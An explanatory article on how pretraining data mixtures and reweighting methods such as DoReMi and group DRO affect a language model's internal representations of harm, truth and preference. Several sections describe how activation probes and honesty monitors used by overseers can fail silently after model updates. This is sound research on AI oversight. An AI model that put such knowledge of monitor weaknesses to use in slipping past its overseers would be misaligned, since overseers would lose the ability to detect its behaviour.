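# How changes in pretraining data affect a language model's internal representations of harm, truth and human preference

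## What a data mixture is, and what it means for a representation to persist

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The first stage of its training, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of web pages, code, academic papers and other text. Developers choose the proportions of these sources, called the data mixture, mostly for their effect on the model's scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The model also learns internal concepts from this text, including some representation of which requests are harmful, which statements are true and which answers people prefer. Developers later build safety measures that rely on these concepts, so changing the data mixture can unintentionally alter those measures.

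### Mixtures and domains

A data mixture is the set of sources a model pretrains on, with the share of training tokens that comes from each. A domain is one source or group of sources in the mixture. It can be as coarse as all code or as fine as web pages about politics. In a survey of the field, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write a mixture over n domains as a list of weights k₁, …, kₙ, none below zero, that add up to one. The text the model trains on then follows the distribution

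P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ,

where Pᵢ is the distribution of text in domain i. With weights of 0.8 for web pages and 0.2 for code, one training token in five is code. Because the weights add up to one, nobody can change a single weight alone. If a developer doubles the share of code and the model's concept of harm shifts, the cause may be the extra code or the missing web text.

The Allen Institute for AI has made public the full data mixture for Olmo 3, its family of open models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) lists both the pool of cleaned text and the 5.93 trillion tokens drawn from it.

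| Domain | Tokens in pool | Share of pool | Tokens in mixture | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
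| Encyclopedic text | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The mixture holds about three times as many code tokens as the pool, so the model was trained on the average piece of code about three times. Other developers use quite different mixtures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four, ranging from C4, which is cleaned web text with no code or mathematics, to the SmolLM3 mixture, in which code and mathematics together make up 15%.

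The method behind the Olmo 3 shares comes from Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, who judged mixtures by how well the resulting models predict correct answers on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering. The model's internal representations play no part in that score. Nor do developers settle a mixture once. The Olmix team describes adding, removing, splitting and revising datasets throughout the development of its models. The changes come in five kinds:

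- Reweighting alters the shares and leaves the documents alone, as when the Olmo team raised code from 1.5% of its pool to 6.9% of its mixture.
- Filtering removes documents by rule or by classifier; the Olmo team's first set of rules cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion.
- Adding brings in a new source, such as the academic PDFs that the team crawled for Olmo 3.
- Rewriting keeps a document's subject and changes its wording, for instance by having another model turn an abusive forum thread into a neutral account of the quarrel.
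- Reordering keeps the text and changes when the model meets it, as when the Olmo team held back question-and-answer pairs and chat examples until late in training.

Filtering and reweighting overlap in practice. A filter that removes half of a forum domain also lowers that domain's share of the mixture, unless the developer replaces the lost tokens with more forum text.

### The stages after pretraining

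Olmo 3 was trained first on the main mixture, then on 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and question answering (a stage called "midtraining"), and then, in a shorter stage, on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues, such as a request for a cover letter followed by a good cover letter. In preference optimization, it learns to favour the better of two answers, such as a clear explanation of a tax rule over a muddled one; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, such as a program that passes its tests.

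Researchers disagree about how much post-training can change. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes an influential view called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and style of response. If that is even roughly right, a concept the model did not learn from the pretraining mixture will be hard to add later. In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues also warn that mixtures with too much narrow or biased text may complicate later safety training, though they did not test this.

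### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A representation is the pattern of activations the model uses to encode a concept.

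A direction is a line through a model's activation space along which a concept varies. To find a direction for harm, researchers usually average the activations for a few hundred harmful requests, do the same for a few hundred harmless ones, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result points from harmless to harmful. Not every concept is represented this linearly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that for facts such as which city is a country's capital, linear structure is closely correlated with how often the pretraining text mentions the two names together. This is one reason to expect the data mixture to affect how linearly a model represents a concept.

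A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a concept from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation x by a learned weight, sums the results, adds an offset, and flags the input if the total, w·x + b, is high enough. A probe for harm should not flag "How can I kill a Python process?" but should flag the same question about a person. Both questions come from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts in which the safe ones deliberately include alarming words.

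Safety tools depend on these learned concepts in different ways. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, and it needs a concept of harm to link refusal to. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 the decision to refuse depends on an internal signal of harm and hardly at all on the model's broader representation of right and wrong (Llama appeared to use the broader one). An honesty probe looks for a truth direction, which separates statements the model encodes as true from those it encodes as false, so that an overseer can catch answers the model represents as false. Reward models, which score answers by predicted human preference and are used to train other models, depend on the most representations, because developers normally build one by training an existing language model further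 on human judgments, and it starts with all of that model's representations, including unwanted ones.

### Four meanings of "the concept persists"

Suppose a developer changes a mixture, trains a new model and reports that its concept of harm is intact. That report could mean any of four things:

1. The concept can still be decoded: a probe trained afresh on the new model finds it.
2. The concept lies in the same direction, so the old probe still works.
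3. The model still uses the concept when it acts.
4. The concept still responds to post-training in the same way.

Decoding is the easiest test for a representation to pass, because the developer refits the probe on the new model's activations. Researchers have recovered a great deal of information from networks this way, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it takes care to say what one can conclude from the presence of information. A harm probe may also be responding to vocabulary rather than harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared harm probes with a classifier that saw only the words of the prompt. The probes did clearly better on XSTest. On other prompts their lead shrank, in one model almost to nothing, and they flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful.

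The test of direction uses a transferred probe, one that the developer carries over from the old model unchanged. A concept can be decodable and still fail this test, as an invented example with two-number activations shows. In the old model, harmful requests cluster around (2, 0) and harmless ones around (−2, 0), each with a scatter of about half a unit. The probe flags anything whose first number is above zero, and it is nearly always right. The developer then trains a new model on a mixture with more code and fewer forum posts, and harmful requests now cluster around (0, 2) and harmless ones around (0, −2). The two groups are as far apart as before, and a refitted probe that uses the second number separates them almost perfectly. The old probe still uses the first number, which is now noise around zero for both groups, so it does no better than chance. Because it keeps producing scores,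 the developer gets no warning that it has failed.

A quarter turn is an extreme case. If the clusters had turned by only 30 degrees, they would sit around (1.7, 1) and (−1.7, −1), and the old probe would still be right almost every time. Tsatsos found roughly this when he applied probes from four base models to each model's chat version and to a reasoning version. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but on XSTest the probes' AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one, changed by less than 0.03. A probe can therefore keep working after the direction has turned, and for anyone running a monitor, whether the probe still works is the more useful thing to check.

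Old probes do fail in practice, though. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations he tested. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the concepts had mostly moved rather than vanished. The, damage varied greatly by concept. Across all his updates, including some that only compressed the model, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes for private personal data, 36% for probes for harmful prompts, and only 8% for probes built on XSTest. Tsatsos also trained his on XSTest, so the two studies agree where they overlap, even though their overall results seem to conflict. The fact that one probe keeps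 working is not enough to infer that others will.

Both studies follow a model and its direct descendants, but a new mixture often means training again from the start. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out that independently trained models can lay out their activations along different axes even when the lists have the same length. An old probe may then fail on a new model for reasons unrelated to the concept. They transferred probes between models by describing each input by its distance from a fixed set of reference examples, but transfer still sometimes failed for properties that a newly trained probe could detect well.

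To test whether a model uses a concept, rather than just where the concept lies in its activations, researchers remove or alter part of the activations and see whether the output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this for a truth probe on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model instructed to answer falsely. They split the activations into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's True or False answer depended on them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. This result comes from one probe on one model, but it means a truth probe could stay accurate after the data mixture changes,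 even if the features that govern the model's answers have changed.

Base models can represent a concept without using it in their answers. Laubrock tested whether models could judge statements containing a negation. Probes decoded the truth perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that did not reflect it until post-training corrected them. The models also had the information needed to tell human-written from AI-written German texts, but post-training made their answers on that task worse on average. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, caution against reading too much into such gaps. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had to recall which task went with which name. At the end of pretraining it got 272 of 400 trials wrong, and a probe recovered the right answer in 225 of those. But a wrong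 top choice does not prove that the model discarded the information, because its scores for the other candidates may still carry it.

How a model's representations respond to post-training matters most to developers who plan to keep their safety training but change the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave them to variants of "Freedom". The broader difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models remained when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Llama and Gemma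 differ in more than their pretraining text, so the comparison shows that the starting model matters but not that the data mixture is the reason.

Laubrock's training experiment suggests how such differences might arise. He added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI-written news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments on chat messages were reversed, in line with what a news-trained probe on the base model had predicted. The effect of the added examples on other kinds of text seems to have depended on how the base model already arranged those texts, and a new mixture may change that arrangement.

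Most of the direct evidence comes from models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters, in large part because of cost. Ettinger and colleagues put training their 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million, and a controlled comparison of two mixtures needs at least two such runs. Results at this scale may not carry over to much larger models, but larger models are not obviously less sensitive to their origins. When Christian and colleagues compared Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of up to 27 billion, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally widened as the models grew.

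## How domain reweighting and group DRO change a mixture

Developers long set the domain shares of a mixture by hand or by simple rules. Chen and colleagues describe these methods in their survey as still the usual starting point, because they need almost no compute. One such rule, temperature sampling, raises each domain's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a corpus is 70% web pages, 25% code and 5% forum posts. With T = 2, the shares become 53.6%, 32.0% and 14.3%, so the smallest domain gains most. Methods that learn the shares from a model's losses can instead lower the share of forum posts. DoReMi, an influential example, builds on group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to reduce its loss on the group of data where it does worst.

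### Training against the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss, its penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. Common text dominates an average. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained one model on Yelp reviews alone and another on 10% Yelp reviews and 90% news. On reviews, the first reached a perplexity of 32 and the second only 43. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

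Their remedy was to minimize the loss on the worst plausible blend of topics instead of the actual blend. A parameter, α, limited how far the worst blend could differ from the actual one. With α = 0.2, no topic could exceed five times its share of the training data. Some topics are hard to predict however good the model is, so with the raw loss, training concentrated almost entirely on difficult text such as long news stories. To correct for this, they subtracted an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty, which came from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. The method cut perplexity on the reviews by 5.5 points.

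Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked with groups that the researcher defines in advance. Their problem has the form

min over θ, max over q, of q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + … + qₘLₘ(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L₁ to Lₘ are its average losses on the m groups, and q is a list of group weights that add up to one. The inner step picks the weights that make the total loss highest, which means putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The outer step looks for the model that does best against that choice. In practice the algorithm moves gradually: it raises the weight of high-loss groups a little, updates the model using the new weights, and repeats.

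One test of group DRO used Waterbirds, a set of edited photographs in which waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary classifier was right 97.3% of the time on average, but only 60.0% on its worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%, and to 84.6% with strong regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. On photographs of faces, group DRO made no difference without regularization, because a model that already fits every training example has no loss left to rebalance. This is much less of a problem in language model pretraining, where the loss never gets near zero.

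Sagawa and colleagues also asked whether normal training with the right fixed group weights could produce the same robust model. Suitable weights always exist when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the paper gives a small counterexample in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 while every fixed set of weights leads to 1.0. Theory for the nonconvex case is still at an early stage. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a single-neuron model.

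### DoReMi step by step

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose a mixture for a larger model. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture. In the main experiments it had 280 million parameters.
2. Start a second model of the same size, the proxy model, and give every domain equal weight.
3. Draw a batch of text with equal shares from all domains. For each token, subtract the reference model's loss from the proxy's and set any negative result to zero. The average over a domain's tokens is its excess loss, λ.
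4. Multiply each domain's weight by exp(ηλ), where the step size η is 1, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
5. Smooth the weights by blending in 0.1% of an equal split, so that none reaches zero.
6. Update the proxy model, with each domain's loss multiplied by its weight. Return to step 3 with a new batch.
7. At the end, average the weights over all the steps and train the large model in the ordinary way on text drawn in those shares.

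DoReMi keeps the domain weights and discards the robust proxy model. The large model never trains against its worst domain, and the counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues shows that the weights alone do not guarantee robustness. In practice, though, the weights worked well when Xie and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on The Pile, a public collection of 22 domains. With DoReMi's weights, the model had lower perplexity in all 22 domains than with the default weights, and it matched the default model's accuracy on question answering and similar tasks in 2.6 times fewer steps. A 1-billion-parameter proxy did worse in every domain than an ordinarily trained model of its size, but the domain weights it produced still improved the large model.

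The table below applies the weight update to the corpus of web pages, code and forum posts. The excess losses are invented, the starting weights are the natural shares instead of equal weights, and the calculation leaves out smoothing.

| | Web | Code | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Excess loss | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Multiplier, exp(λ) | 1.105 | 1.350 | 1.020 |
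| Weight × multiplier | 0.774 | 0.337 | 0.051 |
| Weight after one update | 66.6% | 29.0% | 4.4% |
| Weight after ten updates | 27.2% | 71.9% | 0.9% |
| Average over the ten updates | 47.1% | 50.6% | 2.4% |

The web pages lose weight even though the proxy model could improve on them, because it could improve more on code. The forum's final share would be the average, 2.4%, about half of its starting share. Holding the losses fixed for ten updates exaggerates the effect. In a real run, the proxy would get better at code as code's weight rose, so code's excess loss would shrink. Smoothing would do little for the forum, since with three domains it guarantees each one a share of only 0.03%.

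Reweighting also produces large shifts in real runs. On The Pile, DoReMi raised Pile-CC, a broad sample of web pages, from 11.2% to 60.6% of the mixture. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, fell from 9.3% to 1.5%, or from about 9.7 billion tokens to 1.6 billion over the whole run. Court opinions fell from 3.9% to 0.4%, while philosophy papers rose from 0.3% to 2.7%. Any of these changes could plausibly affect what a model learns about right and wrong.

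The result also depends on the reference model. On the GLaM dataset, DoReMi first gave forums 16% of the mixture and conversations 10%. When Xie and colleagues trained a new reference model on that mixture and ran DoReMi again, forums fell to 4% and conversations rose to 22%.

### Why the objective misses safety concepts

DoReMi reduces each domain to a single number, its average excess loss per token. A safety concept may depend on a small part of a domain, which hardly affects that average. Suppose that 1% of the forum's tokens come from threads in which people explain why they will not help with something dangerous, and that the proxy's loss on those tokens exceeds the reference model's by a large gap of 0.5. If those tokens had no excess loss before, the gap raises the forum's excess loss from 0.020 to 0.025. After one update, the forum's weight is 4.41% instead of 4.39%, and nearly all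 of the added weight goes to other threads.

Excess loss measures only the difference in loss between the small proxy and reference models, so there may be no gap for a concept that neither has learned. Loss also does not show when the direction representing a concept has changed and an old probe will fail.

A model might still learn a concept of harm from a mixture with a smaller share of forum text, because the concept also appears in news, fiction and law. The large model improved on Stack Exchange with a sixth of the original text, so it must have learned much of what it needed from other domains. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, which leaves room for text that helps on all domains. But the published results are averages over whole domains, and average loss on a domain can fall while predictions for a rare kind of passage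 get worse. Merullo and colleagues also found that a fact's linear structure tracks how often its terms appear together, which is another reason for caution.

Splitting the data more finely would make the objective more sensitive. If the threads about refusing to help were their own domain, with 0.05% of the tokens and an excess loss of 0.5, one update would raise their share by about 42%, to 0.07%. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that defining domains by source allows only coarse control, but warn that with very fine domains, group DRO could put all its weight on a few of the worst examples. A developer would also need to know in advance which passages matter to the concept.

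### How developers choose mixtures now

Most newer methods predict a model's performance from its mixture. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues describe the common recipe: train a "swarm" of small models on different mixtures, fit a regression that predicts their scores from the domain shares, and search for the mixture with the best predicted score. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained about five 30-million-parameter models per domain. They fitted a separate regression for each task and chose the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss across tasks. When a new source such as the academic PDFs arrived late, they reused earlier results and searched over fewer shares instead of training a whole new swarm.

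Some methods use an explicit formula, called a mixing law, in place of a general regression. Chen and colleagues give one of the earliest:

L = c + a·exp(t₁k₁ + t₂k₂ + … + tₙkₙ).

Here k₁ to kₙ are the domain shares, c is the lowest loss that any mixture can approach, a scales the part of the loss that depends on the mixture, and each t measures how strongly a domain raises or lowers the loss. If t is −2 for code and −0.5 for web pages, moving ten percentage points of the mixture from web pages to code lowers the exponent by 0.15 and cuts the part of the loss above c by about 14%.

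Lessons from small runs do not always carry over to large ones, though these methods usually assume they do. Chen and colleagues explain in the survey that code and mathematics help most when training is short, and that varied web text becomes more valuable as training continues. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found domains whose order of importance reversed when they used ten times as much data. They also found that DoReMi's weights varied widely during training. Their own method, ByDoRe, learns a probability distribution over possible mixtures, which smooths out this variation, and adjusts the distribution to improve performance on a validation set.

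Yuan and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the mixtures that several methods produced from The Pile, and tested them on 13 benchmarks of reasoning, reading and knowledge. RegMix, in the table, is a regression method of the kind just described.

| Method | Pile-CC web pages | Wikipedia | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 61% | 7% | 47.94% |
| RegMix | 87% | 2% | 48.22% |
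| ByDoRe | 59% | 31% | 48.50% |

The mixtures differ about fifteenfold in their share of Wikipedia, but their scores differ by less than 0.6 points. Benchmarks like these barely distinguish mixtures that might leave a model with quite different representations of truth. If several mixtures score about equally well, developers can choose among them by testing how well the resulting models represent the concepts that their safety tools need, with little loss of capability.

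None of the pretraining methods in the survey appears to have a safety target. They adjust the mixture using loss, quantities derived from loss, or scores on downstream tasks. Later work has not obviously changed this. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), which multiplies each domain's loss by a weight, warns in its ethics statement that the weighting may change the influence of data properties the study did not evaluate. It calls for a safety evaluation before anyone deploys a model trained this way.

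*AutoMixAlign* (2025), the closest method with a safety target, works after pretraining, by adjusting the mixture of data used in preference optimization. One of its experiments balances a helpfulness dataset against a harmlessness dataset. Ordinary training on the two datasets raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, from 51.6% to almost 100%, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, from 8.6% to 6.9%. The adaptive method avoided most of that trade-off, but so did giving the two datasets equal weight.

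Some researchers pursue safety during pretraining by changing something other than domain shares. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) changes the training objective and rewrites some of the text, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when the model sees safety data.

A developer could add a safety target to the regression recipe by training a harm probe on every model in the swarm, recording its accuracy on a difficult test set, and fitting a regression to that accuracy. But a 30-million-parameter model may be too small to have a usable concept of harm, in which case the regression would fit noise. DoGE, another method in the survey, favours domains whose training updates also reduce the loss on a chosen target domain. A developer could choose safety text as the target, but this would optimize the mixture for predicting such text, and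 the model might still not use its concept of harm when it acts.

### Whether reweighting changes the representations

No published study appears to have compared representations of refusal, truth or human preference between models trained on an original data mixture and models trained on the same mixture reweighted by DoReMi or a similar method. The nearest evidence is older and comes mostly from image classifiers, where researchers asked whether group DRO improves a model's features or only changes how the model uses them.

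In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinarily trained classifiers that relied on misleading cues, such as the background behind a bird, and retrained only the last layer on data in which the cue no longer predicted the answer. This was often enough to match the best robust methods. The models had already learned to recognize the birds but had given the background too much weight.

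In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied the same procedure, retraining the last layer of a frozen network, to models trained with group DRO. This amounts to training a probe on the network's representations. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining the last layer changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across four image datasets and two text datasets, one of them online comments labelled for toxicity, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two percentage points over ordinary training after the last layer was retrained. Group DRO changed how the models used the relevant concept but hardly changed how well a probe could decode it.

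These results don't show that reweighting a pretraining mixture is equally harmless, because the experiments reweighted a small dataset while fine-tuning pretrained models, which already had most of the features they needed. One network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group after Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer, compared with 92.9% when they first fine-tuned the whole network. They also found that architecture and pretraining strategy strongly affected feature quality. DoReMi changes pretraining itself, so it acts while the features form. A more reassuring result comes from Izmailov and colleagues' test with BERT, an early language model. Pretraining was crucial for judging whether two sentences contradict each other, but the choice of pretraining data mattered less.

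Later studies suggest that refitting the last layer may not be enough. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on realistic medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the models are still susceptible to misleading cues.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that last-layer retraining helps mainly because the data used for refitting has a better balance of groups. Refitting on data with the same imbalance as the original training data brought no improvement. This matters for anyone who refits a harm probe after changing a mixture. In the toxicity dataset, comments that mention a religion, race or gender are more often toxic, so a probe fitted to an unbalanced sample may learn to flag the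 mention itself. If a developer refits the old and new models' probes on samples with different balances, the probes may give different results even when the two models represent toxicity equally well.

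## Estimating before training whether a concept will be represented well

A developer who plans to cut the share of forum text can work out beforehand how much less often a given concept will appear in the training data. Two lines of research help judge whether the reduction matters. One relates how often a fact appears in the training text to how linearly a model represents it. The other starts from the idea that a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and suggests that rare concepts overlap most. Neither has produced a threshold for harm, honesty or human preference, but they allow a rough estimate that costs far less than a training run.

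### Frequency and linear structure

Merullo and colleagues worked with 25 factual relations, such as countries and their largest cities or musicians and their instruments. (They left one out of the analysis because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.) For each relation, they tested whether a single linear formula could replace the model's own computation. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it has activations s for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and, at the last word and last layer, activations o from which it predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear steps lie between the two. The researchers approximated all of them with

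o ≈ Ws + b,

where the matrix W and the offset b are averages over eight examples of the relation. W comes from the model's derivatives, which give the change in o for a small change in s. If the relation is linear, the same W and b also lead from Cat Stevens to the guitar. The name for this approximation is a linear relational embedding.

To measure the formula's quality, the researchers mainly used a causality score, which is the proportion of edits to s that change the model's prediction as intended. For example, to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, they run the formula backwards to find the change in s that should produce "guitar", make that change inside the model, and let the model finish its computation. Checking whether the formula and the model give the same answer would be simpler but could mislead early in training, when a model may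 give one answer to nearly every question and a formula can match it without capturing the relation.

The team then searched about 2 trillion tokens of training data for about 10,000 names and counted how often the two names in each fact appeared in the same training sequence. Across eight checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the causality score correlated with this count at 0.82. It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

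Relations became almost perfectly linear, with an average causality score above 0.9, once their pairs of names had appeared together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (an older open model with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training a relation passed the threshold. Some relations had passed it after only 41 billion tokens and were already linear by then. Larger models may need fewer exposures, though three models are too few to be sure.

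A model can answer accurately about a relation that falls below the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times per pair. When given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but its causality score was only 44%. If safety concepts behave similarly, a model trained on too few mentions of a concept might still identify harmful requests, but linear probes and steering might be less reliable.

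### Superposition and entanglement

Llama-3.1-8B's representations have 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular. A model that encodes more concepts than that must let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap causes trouble for safety tools because a harm probe also partly responds to concepts whose directions overlap with harm's, and steering a model away from harm also moves it along those directions.

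Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a concept as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other. For directions v₁ to v_N, each of length one, the entanglement of concept i is

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|.

A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. Two opposite directions are also fully entangled, because moving along one always means moving backward along the other, so the definition ignores the sign.

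A result called the Welch bound gives the least overlap that any arrangement can achieve. With N directions in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the largest overlap is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

The bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, which three lines at 60 degrees to each other achieve. For 12 directions in 4 dimensions, it is √(8/44), or about 0.43. It is much lower in a real model, for example 0.015 with 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions.

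Small overlaps can still add up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a limit on the interference for a linear readout along a concept's own direction. If at most k concepts are active at once, each with a strength of at most 1, the others can shift the reading for that concept by at most k times the largest overlap. With 50 active concepts and an overlap of 0.015, the shift could reach 0.75, compared with a reading of 1 for the concept itself at full strength. This is the worst case, and in practice many of the contributions would cancel.

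The Welch bound doesn't determine which concepts overlap most. Li and colleagues examined this with a toy transformer with four layers and only four dimensions. They trained it on sequences from three cyclic Markov chains, simple random processes that step through the same four symbols according to different rules. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, for 12 features in all. They varied how much data one chain contributed and trained ten models with different random seeds for each amount.

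When the chain contributed little data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As the data grew, their entanglement fell to around 0.8, close to that of the other features, but there is no sign that more data would have kept reducing it indefinitely. The features also overlapped more than necessary. Twelve directions in four dimensions can be arranged with a largest overlap of 0.5, although no arrangement reaches the lower bound of 0.43.

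*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other toy models, where the most important features are nearly perpendicular to the rest and less important ones overlap more. The evidence from real language models is less direct. Li and colleagues also found that toxicity probes were more accurate in 1-billion-parameter models trained with added toxic text, but probe accuracy does not measure entanglement.

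Overlap can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. When the networks had few dimensions, or when training penalized large weights, words that occur together received overlapping directions. This helped the networks reconstruct the record, because "December" is evidence for "Christmas". A direction for harm might overlap with one for violence for the same reason. That overlap could help a harm probe on ordinary text but cause a false alarm on a question about killing a Python process. A developer therefore needs to know which concepts overlap with harm and by how much. A new data mixture can change both, since it changes which words and topics occur together.

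### Counting exposures under two mixtures

Entanglement is hard to predict before training, because nobody knows how many concepts a large model will encode. Exposures are easier to estimate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as one exposure, for example a passage in which someone explains why a request is dangerous.
2. Count exposures in a sample of each domain and divide by the number of tokens in the sample. This gives a rate, rᵢ, for domain i.
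3. Multiply each rate by the domain's share, kᵢ, add up the results, and multiply by the total number of training tokens, T. The expected number of exposures is T(k₁r₁ + k₂r₂ + … + kₙrₙ).
4. Repeat the calculation for the new mixture. Compare the two results with each other and with a threshold from a model of similar size.

Suppose a developer trains on one trillion tokens, and a concept appears once in every 20 million forum tokens and nowhere else. A sample of 2 billion forum tokens would contain about 100 exposures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. If forums make up 5% of the mixture, the training data contains 50 billion forum tokens and 2,500 exposures to the concept. In the earlier reweighting example, the forum's share averaged 2.4% and ended at 0.87%. The table compares the three shares with the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found.

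| Forum share | Exposures | OLMo-7B (1,000) | GPT-J (2,000) | OLMo-1B (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | Above | Above | Below |
| 2.4% | 1,200 | Above | Below | Below |
| 0.87% | about 435 | Below | Below | Below |

Most concepts appear in more than one domain, which can reduce the loss of exposures. Suppose the same concept also appears once per 500 million tokens of web text. Web pages made up 70% of the original mixture in the reweighting example, so they add 1,400 exposures, for a total of 3,900. By the tenth update, the web share has fallen too, to 27.2%, and the total is about 980. The combined count falls by a factor of four, compared with nearly six for the forum count alone.

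The thresholds are also averages over the pairs in a relation, not totals. If a relation covers 100 countries, an average of 1,000 co-occurrences means 100,000 in total. A concept of harm may resemble a relation more than a single fact, because it connects many kinds of request, such as those about poisoning or fraud, with the judgment that they are dangerous. A developer would then have to count each kind separately. If the 2,500 exposures covered 25 kinds of harm, each kind would average only 100.

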